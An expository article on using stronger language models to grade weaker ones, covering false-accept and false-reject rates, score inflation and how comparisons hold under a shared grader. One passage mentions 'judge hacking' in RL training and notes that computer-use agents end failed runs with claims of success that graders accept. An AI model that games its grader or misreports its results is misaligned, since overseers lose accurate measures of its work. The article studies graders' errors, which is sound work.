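# Grading a weaker language model with a stronger one: absolute scores and comparisons under the same grader

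## What it means for a stronger model to grade a weaker one

Researchers who test a language model need to know how many of its answers are right, and they increasingly use a second language model to grade them. This practice is called "LLM-as-a-judge" (LLM stands for large language model). Often the model being tested is small, because small models are cheap to train and experiment on, and the grader is a more capable commercial model. The score then depends on both how often the small model is right and how reliably the grader tells right answers from wrong ones.

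A grader that accepts many wrong answers tends to report too high an accuracy. A common reply is that a score matters only in comparison with another, such as an older method's, and that the grader's errors cancel because the same grader marked both. *aipsy-judge* (2026), which describes a grader for the psychological safety of chatbots, argues that leniency alone would be tolerable because "a uniform shift cancels in comparisons". Whether that is true depends on how the grader errs and on which aspect of the comparison needs to stay accurate.

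### A small model, a large grader and two training methods

In *Self-Retrospection Distillation*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, to solve problems using tools such as search. One of their baselines was GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a widely used form of reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, and training reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. The new method also shows the model how its attempts failed and trains it to predict such pitfalls from the question alone.

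One of the tests was BrowseComp-Plus, a set of search questions that take a long series of tool calls. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna graded the answers. For each question, it received the small model's response and the correct answer. It was told to pick out the final answer in the response, compare it with the correct one without trying to solve the problem itself, and finish with a yes or a no. The reported accuracy is the share of yes verdicts. Averaged over eight attempts per question, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 13.25 percent with GRPO alone and 22.77 percent with the new method added.

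A reader can draw three conclusions from those two numbers: the new method is better, it is better by 9.5 percentage points, and it makes the model about 1.7 times as accurate. None of these requires 22.77 percent to be the model's true accuracy, but each depends on an assumption about how gpt-5.6-luna grades.

### Why the grader is usually the stronger model

A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but free-form answers are harder to mark because the same answer can take many forms. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) cites earlier work in which exact matching and word overlap missed many correct answers from language models. Zhang and colleagues therefore combined exact matching with a model grader on two easier search benchmarks. A program first looked for an exact match with the answer key. If it found none, the grader judged the answer, with instructions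 to accept equivalents such as "USA" for "United States". The grader could therefore raise the string-matching score but not lower it. On BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers are long, the grader is the primary judge.

Human experts can also grade free-form answers, but they are expensive. *Performance of LLMs on Stochastic Modeling Operations Research Problems* (2025) describes qualified human graders as ideal but beyond its budget, so it used GPT-4o to mark each solution three times and took the average as the score.

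Cost explains why a model does the grading, but not why it should be a stronger one. The intuitive reason is that a grader that knows no more than the model it grades often won't know the answers to the same questions. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites a related 2025 proof that a grader no more accurate than the models it evaluates can save at most half of the ground-truth labels the evaluation would otherwise need, even with a statistical correction for the grader's bias.

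Graders measure accuracy, as on BrowseComp-Plus, and supply rewards in training. In *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to answer factual questions. No fixed rule could check the answers, so a language model graded them, giving a reward of 1 if an answer was equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise. Unlike measuring accuracy, rewarding answers changes the model, because training pushes it toward whatever the grader accepts.

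Grading a weaker model with a stronger one is easily confused with its reverse, weak-to-strong supervision. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) had weak models label training examples, then trained much stronger models, up to GPT-4, on those labels. The difficulty in that setup is that the supervisor knows less than its student, which they meant to stand in for a future in which people must supervise systems more capable than themselves. Their measure, the performance gap recovered, starts from the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach if trained on correct labels. It is the fraction of that gap the strong model closes when trained on the weak model's labels.

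A supervisor that knows more can still be a poor grader. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school mathematics, mostly under larger graders that saw the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. In one problem, the 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41. A 7-billion-parameter grader accepted the solution. A model that size can easily add three small numbers, but here it had to check the last line of a fluent solution whose other lines were all correct. *OSReward* (2026), a benchmark for models that grade computer-use agents, describes a similar weakness. These graders rely more on the agent's own account of its work than on the screenshots, so they can easily miss a failed run that ends with a claim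 of success.

### The four outcomes of a verdict

The policy, a term from reinforcement learning, is the model whose answers are graded, and the grader is the model that scores them. The reference label is the verdict that counts as true for a given answer, whether it comes from an answer key, a program or human experts. It differs from a reference answer, which is a text the grader may or may not be given. In the BrowseComp-Plus case, gpt-5.6-luna had the reference answer but could still have misjudged whether a response matched it.

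With two possible labels and two possible verdicts, each graded answer falls into one of four cells. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate the problem with a grader that accepts 90 percent of right answers and 30 percent of wrong ones. If a policy gives 400 answers and 100 of them are right, such a grader would on average produce these counts:

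| | Grader accepts | Grader rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right by the reference label | 90 (true accept) | 10 (false reject) | 100 |
| Wrong by the reference label | 90 (false accept) | 210 (true reject) | 300 |
| Total | 180 | 220 | 400 |

The true-accept rate s is the share of right answers the grader accepts, here 90 of 100, or 0.9. The false-accept rate f is the share of wrong answers it accepts, here 90 of 300, or 0.3. The solution with the total of 31 was a false accept. A permissive grader has a high f. Statisticians call s the sensitivity and 1 − f the specificity; Lee and colleagues write s as q1 and f as 1 − q0.

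The table also shows two kinds of accuracy. True accuracy, θ, is the share of answers that are correct according to the reference label (100 of 400, or 25 percent). Measured accuracy, p, is the share that the grader accepts (180 of 400, or 45 percent). The inflation is p − θ, here 20 points, and it is negative when a grader understates accuracy. Inflation depends on θ as well as on s and f.

The difference s − f is the grader's discrimination, J, which is 0.6 in the example. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend choosing a grader by its J, which they trace to Youden's index, a statistic from medical testing. J runs from −1 to 1. A grader that accepts every answer has a perfect s of 1, but its f is also 1, so its J is 0. It reports 100 percent accuracy for every policy. A negative J means that the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones.

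More familiar measures of grader quality are less useful here because they change with the policy even when the grader does not. In the table, the grader's verdict agrees with the reference label on 300 of 400 answers, or 75 percent. If the same grader scores a better policy, one with 300 right answers out of 400, agreement rises to 85 percent even though s, f and J do not change.

The word "leniency" has more than one meaning. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) defines it as the share of a grader's errors that are false accepts. By that definition, the grader above has a leniency of 90 percent on the weaker policy and 50 percent on the better one. Elsewhere, the word is used for graders that give marks on a scale. A lenient grader's average mark is above some reference, and a severe grader's is below it.

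The verdicts alone are not enough to estimate s and f. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) notes that answering questions about the grader itself requires either reference labels or varied wordings of its instructions. The usual solution is a calibration set, a sample of answers that have both a grader verdict and a reference label. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) provides an example. Its grader, GPT-4o, was somewhat permissive by design, with instructions to mark a response correct if any part of it contained fitting information. Two of the researchers marked 235 responses by the same criteria, and GPT-4o agreed with one of them on 90.2 percent and with the other on 86.0 percent. These agreement rates are respectable, but they do not show how the remaining errors divide between false accepts and false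 rejects. Because the researchers followed the same permissive criteria, their labels also could not reveal whether those criteria were too generous.

### What it would mean for a comparison to survive

Suppose a baseline policy has true accuracy θ₁ and a new policy has true accuracy θ₂, and the same grader measures them as p₁ and p₂. The claim that the grader's errors do not affect the comparison can mean three things.

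| What survives | Condition | In the BrowseComp-Plus case |
|---|---|---|
| Order | p₂ > p₁ exactly when θ₂ > θ₁ | The new method is better |
| Size of the difference | p₂ − p₁ = θ₂ − θ₁ | It gains 9.5 points |
| Ratio | p₂ / p₁ = θ₂ / θ₁ | It is 1.7 times as accurate |

A grader that preserves the size of the gain or the ratio of the scores also preserves their order, but it can preserve the order while changing both the size and the ratio. It can also preserve one of those two without the other. As a hypothetical example, if gpt-5.6-luna had added 5 points to both scores, the true accuracies would be 8.25 and 17.77 percent. The gain would still be 9.5 points, but the true ratio would be about 2.2 instead of 1.7. If it had instead inflated both scores by a quarter, the ratio would be unchanged, but the true gain would be 7.6 points. When two policies really differ in accuracy and the grader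 inflates their scores, the measured gain and ratio can't both be correct. If the measured and true accuracies have the same ratio r, their differences are (r − 1)p₁ and (r − 1)θ₁, which are equal only when p₁ = θ₁.

Published claims differ in which of these they rely on, and some don't make it explicit. Order is the most common. *Mind The Gap (MTG-AD)* (2026), a study of automatic audio descriptions for video, supports using model graders to rank systems, provided that the same grader scores every system. Rhodes and Singer (2026), who measure how well models comply with written policies in *BMMS*, also base their claims on order. They describe the cancellation argument for differences between scores as a design rationale, which they had too little data to establish.

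*Wrong and More Confident* (2026) tests language models on a graduate economics exam that includes misleading details, and reports that the effect of those details is the same size under either of two graders. This is reassuring about the choice between the two graders, but it is weaker evidence than a check against reference labels, because both graders may distort a difference in the same way.

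Ratios between models' scores are the most easily distorted by the choice of grader. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how far chatbots encourage one-sided emotional attachment, had two graders score the same conversations. The highest-scoring model's score was 7.1 times the lowest under one grader and 2.4 times under the other, largely because the second grader rarely gave a zero, which raised the lowest scores. The paper makes claims only about the order of the models and treats the effect sizes as specific to its main grader.

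All three versions assume that the grader stays fixed. According to *GIM* (2026), a researcher who scores a new model with a different grader cannot tell whether the model is stronger or the grader is more lenient.

They also assume that the grader scores each answer separately. In a paired comparison, two policies answer the same items, and the grader marks each answer without seeing the other policy's. In pairwise judging, the grader sees two answers side by side and picks the better one, as in the arena data that *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* analyses. Pairwise judging gives no accuracy figure for either policy, so there is none to inflate in the sense above, but it has its own errors, such as a preference for whichever answer comes first.

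*AdaPRA* (2026), a study of agents for data science, subtracts the baseline's score from the new method's score on each task. This pairing removes differences in task difficulty, because both policies faced the same tasks. It does not remove the grader's errors, because those depend on the answers, and the two policies wrote different answers.

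## How a permissive grader raises measured accuracy

A permissive grader usually raises the measured accuracy because its false accepts outnumber its false rejects. The size of the increase depends on the model being graded as well as the grader, since a grader can only accept wrong answers if the model gives some.

### The formula for measured accuracy

Take a policy with true accuracy θ and pick one of its answers at random. With probability θ the answer is right, and the grader accepts it with probability s. With probability 1 − θ the answer is wrong, and the grader accepts it with probability f. Adding the two gives the measured accuracy to expect:

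p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Multiplying out the last term and collecting everything that contains θ gives

p = f + (s − f)θ = f + Jθ

The measured score p is a linear function of true accuracy θ. A policy that gets every answer wrong scores f, and each point of true accuracy adds J points to the score. The grader in the earlier table of counts had s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, so a policy with 25 percent true accuracy should score 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.45, which matches the count of 180 accepted answers out of 400. Lee and colleagues use the same function and credit a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen with inverting it to recover θ from p.

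Subtracting θ from both sides gives the inflation:

p − θ = f(1 − θ) − (1 − s)θ

Here f(1 − θ) is the share of all answers that are false accepts, and (1 − s)θ is the share that are false rejects. As a policy improves, the grader sees fewer wrong answers it could accept and more right answers it could reject. If the grader's error rates stay fixed, inflation therefore falls steadily, from f for a policy that is always wrong to −(1 − s) for one that is always right.

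Inflation is zero where the two shares are equal, at

θ = f / (f + 1 − s)

Above this turning point, even a permissive grader understates accuracy. For the grader with f = 0.3 and s = 0.9, the turning point is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1) = 0.75. Lee and colleagues plot the same case, and their line crosses from overstatement to understatement at 75 percent.

A larger test does not remove the error, because adding answers narrows the confidence interval around p rather than around the true accuracy. Lee and colleagues simulated this grader on tests of 1,000 answers, 10,000 times at each of 21 levels of true accuracy. A 95 percent confidence interval should contain the true accuracy in about 95 percent of repetitions. The interval around the raw score almost never did, except at a few levels of true accuracy.

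For a single policy, the formula holds whatever causes the grader's mistakes, because s and f are the rates at which the grader accepted that policy's right and wrong answers. Using s and f measured on one set of answers for another set assumes that the rates are the same on both.

### A strict grader and a permissive one

Suppose a policy answers 1,000 questions and gets 400 right, so its true accuracy is 40 percent. A strict grader has s = 0.90 and f = 0.05, and a permissive one has s = 0.98 and f = 0.30. On average they would produce these counts:

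| | Strict grader | Permissive grader | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, of 400 | 360 | 392 | +32 |
| Wrong answers accepted, of 600 | 30 | 180 | +150 |
| All answers accepted, of 1,000 | 390 | 572 | +182 |
| Measured accuracy | 39.0% | 57.2% | +18.2 points |

Replacing the strict grader with the permissive one raises the score by 18.2 points, even though the policy is unchanged. Of that increase, 3.2 points come from correct answers that the strict grader had rejected. The other 15 points come from additional wrong answers that the permissive grader accepts.

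The strict grader comes within a point of the truth, but not because it makes almost no mistakes. It rejects 40 right answers and accepts 30 wrong ones, and these errors nearly offset each other because the policy's accuracy happens to lie close to the grader's turning point of 33.3 percent. The permissive grader's turning point is 93.75 percent, so it overstates nearly every policy that researchers are likely to test. The two graders would report the following scores for policies of different strength, with the inflation in brackets:

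| True accuracy | Strict grader reports | Permissive grader reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5.0% (+5.0) | 30.0% (+30.0) |
| 20% | 22.0% (+2.0) | 43.6% (+23.6) |
| 40% | 39.0% (−1.0) | 57.2% (+17.2) |
| 60% | 56.0% (−4.0) | 70.8% (+10.8) |
| 80% | 73.0% (−7.0) | 84.4% (+4.4) |
| 100% | 90.0% (−10.0) | 98.0% (−2.0) |

### When the higher score is the better one

A permissive grader can raise measured accuracy by accepting correct answers that a stricter grader rejects. *Inside-Out* (2025), a study of factual knowledge in language models, compared a model grader with exact matching. Exact matching accepted 669 answers, and the model grader accepted another 2,887, which raised the total more than fivefold. The researchers checked 135 of these extra answers by hand and found 129 of them right. At that rate, roughly 2,760 of the extra answers were right and 130 were wrong.

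A model grader can also be too strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), which tests models on questions about statutes, compared a grader's verdicts on GPT-4o's answers with human ratings. The humans accepted 72.0 percent of the answers and the grader accepted 62.1 percent. The grader falsely accepted only 0.9 percent of all answers but falsely rejected 10.8 percent, including some that were factually consistent but not specific enough to pass. These shares imply s = 0.85, f = 0.03 and a turning point of about 18 percent. With those error rates, the grader would understate the accuracy of any policy above that point.

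The grader and the human raters agreed on 88.3 percent of answers. If the shares of wrong answers accepted and correct answers rejected had been swapped, agreement would have been the same, but the grader would have reported an accuracy of 81.9 percent instead of 62.1. A high agreement rate therefore limits how far the grader's accuracy figure can be from the human raters' figure, but doesn't show which is higher.

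A strict grader and a permissive one sometimes differ on only a single marking rule. In *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025), researchers checked how three models graded mathematics answers, using samples of 100. They reported a 15 percent false positive rate and no false negatives for Gemma-2-27b, but no false positives and a 10 percent false negative rate for GPT-4o. All the errors involved units. A clear instruction about missing or mismatched units might have removed much of the disagreement, though the researchers don't report testing one.

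### Fourteen models grading feedback on Python programs

In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), Jain, Ahmed and colleagues measured both error rates on a task with many acceptable answers. They used 366 incorrect Python programs that high-school students had written for 69 assignments. Each of 14 language models corrected every program with as few changes as possible and gave the student feedback on particular lines. Each model then graded the feedback from all 14, including its own.

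The grader received the assignment, the student's program, the corrected version, the test results and the feedback. Its instructions were to identify the student's mistakes, compare the two programs, and then mark each piece of feedback as valid or invalid. Human experts had labelled nearly 6,000 pieces of feedback from six of the models. They counted feedback as invalid if it made an incorrect suggestion or referred to code that was not in the student's program. Labelling the feedback from five of the six models took about 200 hours, and the labels for the sixth came from an earlier dataset.

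Most of the graders accepted more than 96 percent of the valid feedback but caught less than 25 percent of the invalid feedback. In the notation used here, s was above 0.96 and f above 0.75. AICET's own summary, *Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, gives these figures for all 14 models, but the paper reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro was an exception. It caught 53.5 percent of the invalid feedback, the most of any grader, and accepted 83.8 percent of the valid feedback, the least.

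This high false-accept rate inflated measured accuracy by only about 2 points, because only about 7.5 percent of the labelled feedback was invalid and the graders had few chances to accept bad feedback. With s = 0.96 and f = 0.75, the formula gives a measured accuracy of 94.4 percent for a true accuracy of 92.5 percent. If those error rates held for a policy that is right 40 percent of the time, its measured accuracy would be 83.4 percent. A grader that accepted everything would have agreed with the experts on this feedback about 92.5 percent of the time.

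Experts judged 92.8 percent of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback valid, while the graders' figures ranged from 75.2 to 97.6 percent. The lowest figure was 17.6 points too low, the largest error by any single grader, even though the paper's main finding is that graders are too agreeable. The largest overstatement for that model was 4.8 points. No grader could have overstated the figure by more than 7.2 points, because a grader that accepts everything reports 100 percent.

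Missing verdicts may explain part of the understatement. About 9.7 percent of the gradings produced no usable verdict, for instance because the grader's output did not match the feedback it was supposed to mark. When Jain and colleagues combined the 14 graders by majority vote, the largest error was 14.8 points, and it fell to 4.8 points after they recovered most of the missing verdicts by matching the text more loosely.

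They did better with a veto, which rejected a piece of feedback if at least 4 of the 14 graders marked it invalid. This reduced the largest error to 2.8 points, even though the veto missed 69 percent of the invalid feedback. The error was small partly because five of the six labelled models had true accuracies between 92.8 and 95.4 percent, close to the turning point of about 94 percent that the formula gives for the veto's overall rates, s = 0.955 and f = 0.691. With the same rates, a policy with a true accuracy of 40 percent would score about 80 percent. Choosing the threshold of four also required human labels. No voting rule could have caught all the invalid feedback, since more than a quarter of it was accepted by all 14 graders.

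### Error rates where wrong answers are common

Permissiveness matters more on tasks that policies often fail. Human annotators judged 57 percent of the 1,019 computer-use runs in *OSReward* to be failures. The 27 graders tested on the benchmark accepted failed runs far more often than they rejected successful ones. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, the graders averaged 52 percent accuracy, and the best one scored below 70 percent.

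Small graders also tend to err toward acceptance, though the imbalance can be modest. *SLMJury* (2026) found that about 60 to 65 percent of the mistakes made by its three best small graders, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, were false accepts. The rest were false rejects, which partly offset the inflation. If such a grader misjudged 10 percent of all answers, it would raise measured accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

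The same policy can inflate scores by very different amounts on two parts of one test. Leung, Lumer and colleagues tested eight graders on 624 citations in a long research report (*Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, 2026). For each citation, the grader decided whether the source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. One claim described a Taylor series as a finite sum and cited a calculus textbook, which was relevant but did not support the claim because it defined the series as an infinite sum. By the human-reviewed labels, 79.3 percent of the citations were relevant but only 18.4 percent supported their claims, because the researchers had deliberately planted errors.

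If each grader from the running example had the same error rates on both questions, the permissive grader would overstate relevance by 4.6 points and factual support by 24.1. The strict grader would understate relevance by 6.9 points and overstate support by 2.2. A grader can therefore look severe on one question and lenient on the other even when its error rates don't change.

Leung and colleagues measure inflation directly and call it "pass-rate drift". Their eight graders differed substantially in drift even when their F1 scores were similar. F1 is a common summary of classification quality, but like agreement, it does not show whether a grader's errors tend to be wrong passes or wrong failures.

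### Inflated marks on a scale

Many graders give marks instead of yes-or-no verdicts. Inflation is then the average difference between the grader's mark and a reference mark, and s and f apply only once someone sets a pass mark. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026), four of five model graders gave higher marks on average than human experts. Grok 4.3 had the smallest inflation of the four, at 2.01 points, but its marks differed from the experts' by an average of 13.03 points when the direction was ignored. Some of its marks were too high and others too low, and these errors partly cancelled out in the average, so a small average difference does not always mean accurate marking.

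*Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) shows how inflated marks affect decisions. Huang and Zhou had GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, assess 232 papers submitted to ICLR 2025, a machine learning conference. They compared the results with the average score from each paper's human reviewers, on a scale from 1 to 10. In three methods, the model scored papers on that scale, either one at a time, beside similar papers with known scores, or in groups of five. In the other two, it chose the better of two papers, and Huang and Zhou calculated scores from its choices using either Elo ratings, a system from chess, or a Swiss tournament.

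The absolute-scoring methods inflated scores by 1.98 to 2.78 points on average. In the main comparison, where the model read only titles and abstracts, Elo inflated scores by 0.67 points and the Swiss tournament by 0.04. All three human reviewers gave a 1 to a rejected paper on mapping the history of a research field, but all three absolute-scoring methods initially gave it a 7.

Huang and Zhou counted a score of 6 or more as an acceptance. When the model rated papers individually, 97 percent of its scores fell between 6 and 8, so it rejected only 4.3 percent of the papers that human reviewers had scored below 6. Elo rejected 66.4 percent of them. Together with the reported accuracies, these figures imply that direct rating accepted about 97 percent of all the papers and Elo about 44 percent, while 39.7 percent had human scores of 6 or more. Direct rating inflated scores by an average of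 2.13 points, which raised the acceptance rate by nearly 58 percentage points because so many papers crossed the threshold.

These results do not show that comparing papers gives a model better judgment. Huang and Zhou stretched the comparative scores to fill the scale from 1 to 10, which pulls their average toward the middle, close to the human average of 5.16. They did not rescale the absolute scores, and they warn that the two inflation figures are not directly comparable. The two methods also ordered the papers about equally well, with rank correlations with the human scores of 0.422 for direct rating and 0.410 for Elo.

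To compare how well the methods ordered papers, regardless of how high they scored them, Huang and Zhou ran the methods on all 11,513 scored submissions and analysed the 8,655 that were not withdrawn. They set each method's threshold so that it rejected the same share of papers as the human scores did. Direct rating then agreed with the human decisions slightly better than Elo, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.112 against 0.079. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 being perfect, so both results are poor. A real conference would also have to estimate the right rejection rate in advance. Averaging several direct ratings did not help at the original threshold, because it reduced the random variation in the scores but left them just as high.

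The amount of inflation also depended on the model. Under direct rating, Llama 3.3-70B inflated the scores by 3.42 points and GPT-oss-120B by 0.99. Comparisons increased the inflation for GPT-oss-120B, to 1.11 points with Elo and 3.82 with the Swiss tournament.

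## Whether stronger graders are more permissive

Experiments that compare graders find no consistent link between strength and permissiveness. A stronger grader sometimes gives higher scores because it can more often tell what a clumsy answer means, but it can also notice mistakes that a weaker one misses, which lowers scores.

### How strength changes the two error rates

A stronger grader can have a higher true-accept rate s, because a larger model recognises more ways of wording the same answer. *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* (2025) compared two Qwen3 graders, with 4 and 235 billion parameters, whose accuracy differed by only 1.4 percent on average. The smaller one was usually more conservative and marked some unusual rewordings of the right answer as wrong. Similarly, the small graders in *SLMJury* sometimes rejected correct solutions to competition mathematics problems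 when the notation was uncommon. When a stronger grader raises a score by accepting such answers, the new score is more accurate.

A stronger grader could also have a higher false-accept rate f, because a model that can complete a half-finished argument may credit the policy with steps it left out. In *OSReward*, accepting an incomplete computer task as a success accounted for two-thirds of all errors and was every grader's most common mistake. But these results do not link the mistake to strength, since the minority of graders that leaned towards strictness included both GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku, a much smaller model.

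A strong grader can lower f by rejecting wrong answers despite persuasive explanations. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) showed graders the policy's reasoning as well as its answer. The weak grader, Qwen3-8B, then accepted more answers. On a set of factual questions, most of the increase came from wrong answers that it had at first rejected. The strong grader instead wrongly changed its verdict to a rejection on 14 percent of samples, so closer scrutiny can also lower s.

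Even a grader that is better on both rates can move a score either way. If s rises by Δs and f falls by Δf, the measured accuracy of a policy with true accuracy θ changes by

Δp = θΔs − (1 − θ)Δf

Suppose a weaker grader accepts 85 percent of correct answers and 30 percent of incorrect ones (s = 0.85, f = 0.30), while a stronger grader accepts 95 percent and 20 percent (s = 0.95, f = 0.20). Switching to the stronger grader raises the score of a policy that is right 75 percent of the time from 71.25 to 76.25 percent, but lowers the score of a policy that is right 25 percent of the time from 43.75 to 38.75 percent. A more accurate grader can therefore seem stricter when the policy is weak.

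### Five models that grade one another

*CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) used five models both as policies and as graders: Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models were tested on MT-Bench and MindEval. MT-Bench has 80 two-turn questions in eight categories, and graders score the answers from 1 to 10. Each model answered every question ten times and all five graded every answer, which gave 4,000 scores per policy. In MindEval, a model supports a simulated patient through a ten-turn therapy session, and graders score the session from 1 to 5 on qualities such as empathy, safety and clinical appropriateness. Each model completed five sessions for each of 50 scenarios, and the five graders' scores came to 1,250 per policy.

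The experiment had no reference labels. A grader's bias towards a policy is instead its average score for that policy minus the average from all five graders. A positive number means that the grader is lenient compared with the panel, and an error that all five share does not appear at all. The tables below apply that subtraction to the published averages, so rounding can shift an entry by about 0.01. The first covers MT-Bench, with the weakest policy on the left:

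| Grader | Qwen | Llama | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.89 | 0.00 | −0.65 | −0.81 | −0.73 | −0.26 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +1.26 | +0.84 | +0.45 | +0.09 | +0.23 | +0.57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.14 | −0.61 | −0.09 | −0.23 | −0.07 | −0.43 |
| GPT-5.2 | −1.04 | −0.97 | −0.70 | −0.05 | −0.55 | −0.66 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.03 | +0.71 | +1.01 | +0.99 | +1.13 | +0.77 |
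| *Panel's average score* | *7.13* | *7.87* | *8.61* | *8.72* | *8.75* | |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that a grader's strictness does not track its capability. The most lenient grader was Gemini, which was also the best policy by the panel's scores, and the next most lenient was Llama, the second-weakest policy. GPT-5.2 and Claude, both close to Gemini in ability, scored every policy below the panel average, the weakest by more than a point.

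The same graders behaved differently on MindEval:

| Grader | Qwen | Llama | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Average bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | +0.78 | +0.30 | −0.57 | +0.11 | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.90 | +0.89 | +0.24 | +0.58 | +0.64 | +0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.74 | −0.55 | +0.41 | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.39 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.16 | −0.24 | −0.38 | −0.17 | −0.22 | −0.23 |
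| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.79 | −0.40 | +0.29 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.16 |
| *Panel's average score* | *2.48* | *3.40* | *4.43* | *3.93* | *3.85* | |

Zhu and colleagues describe Gemini as the most lenient grader on MT-Bench and one of the harshest on MindEval. Its average bias changed sign between the two, but its harshness on MindEval fell almost entirely on the two weakest policies, and it was slightly generous to the other three.

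The panel's scores also give a rough ranking of the five models by ability. On MT-Bench, a grader's ability and leniency are almost uncorrelated (rank correlation 0.1). On MindEval, the rank correlation is −0.9, so the stronger models were generally harsher graders. Neither benchmark supports the idea that stronger graders are more lenient, but five graders are too few to establish a pattern, and part of each bias comes from models favouring their own answers.

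### Rotating the graders

Scores from any single grader in this panel reflect that grader's biases. When one grader scores one answer per question on MT-Bench, the choice of grader accounts for more than 94 percent of the variance in a policy's overall score. Adding questions does not help, because the grader's bias affects all of them. Three different models ranked first on MT-Bench depending on the grader. When Qwen graded a single answer per question, its scores put it level with Gemini at the top, although the panel ranked it last.

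*CyclicJudge* rotates the graders. Zhu and colleagues treat each score as the sum of five parts: the policy's average score across the whole panel, the difficulty of the question, chance variation between answers, the grader's bias, and leftover noise. The five graders' biases towards a policy add up to zero by definition, so they cancel if each grader marks the same number of that policy's answers, even when a grader is biased for one policy and against another. With five answers to a question, the first grader marks the first answer, the second marks the second, and so on. If there are fewer answers than graders, the method shuffles the question order and continues the rotation from one question to the next.

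Rotating graders takes no more calls than using a single grader. Each method's variance is the expression in the table below divided by the total number of calls, where σ²β, σ²γ and σ²ε are the variances due to answers, graders and noise. The table omits the variance due to questions because it is the same for all the methods. The last two columns show how often each method ranked a different policy first on MT-Bench than the full panel did.

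| Who grades | Variance, times number of calls | Different winner, 5 calls per question | Different winner, 50 calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader throughout | grader bias never averages out | 51.3% | about 50% |
| A random grader for each answer | σ²β + σ²γ + σ²ε | 32.8% | 6.7% |
| All five graders for each answer | 5σ²β + σ²ε | 27.2% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | σ²β + σ²ε | 20.0% | 0.2% |

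Having all five graders mark every answer also cancels their biases, but the same budget then covers only a fifth as many answers. Rotation avoids this reduction, but the score it gives still reflects the panel's average opinion. If all five graders accept the same kind of wrong answer, the rotated score will be inflated too.

### Twelve graders and 2,377 essays

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) uses human scores as an outside reference. The audit's hypotheses and analysis were fixed before data collection. Twelve models from four providers graded 977 Portuguese practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary-school exam, on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven of them also graded 1,400 English essays from the public ASAP collection. Each grader scored every essay three times.

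On the Portuguese essays, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human scores and was the only lenient grader. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most severe, averaging 189 points below them. The human scores are an uncertain baseline because they came from online practice platforms that document little about their markers, but this does not affect the 219-point gap between the two models.

The graders' correlations with the human scores all fell between .47 and .56. Correlation doesn't measure severity, since subtracting 100 points from every essay's score leaves it unchanged. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correlation and Amazon's Nova Lite the lowest, but they were almost equally severe, at 147 and 148 points below the human scores.

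The price tier of each model offers a rough proxy for its strength. Averaging Sunkavalli's severity figures within each tier gives the following:

| Price tier | Graders | Portuguese essays, points of 1,000 | Range within the tier | English essays, percent of scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheap | 6 | −62 | +30 to −148 | −20.2 |
| Middle | 4 (3 for English) | −102 | −56 to −189 | −18.9 |
| Premium | 2 | −137 | −127 to −147 | −17.5 |

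The expensive graders were more severe than the cheap ones on the Portuguese essays and slightly milder on the English essays. Differences within a tier can be larger than differences between tiers. Among Anthropic's 4.5 models, the middle-sized Sonnet was the mildest on the Portuguese essays, at −56 points, while the smaller Haiku and the larger Opus were at −137 and −127.

The two trained human markers of each English essay set differed in average severity by at most 1 percent of the scale, while the model graders were spread over 15 to 33 percent of it. The model graders' order of severity also depended on how the rubric was worded. Rewriting the Portuguese rubric barely changed the order (Kendall's τ = .89), but rewriting the English one changed it more (τ = .56).

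Severity also varied with essay quality. On the Portuguese essays, graders averaged 62 points above the human score for the weakest fifth and 216 points below it for the strongest fifth. Sunkavalli warns that these figures overstate the effect because of regression to the mean. Human scores contain errors, so the lowest-scoring fifth includes essays that a person marked too low by chance, which any second marker would tend to score higher.

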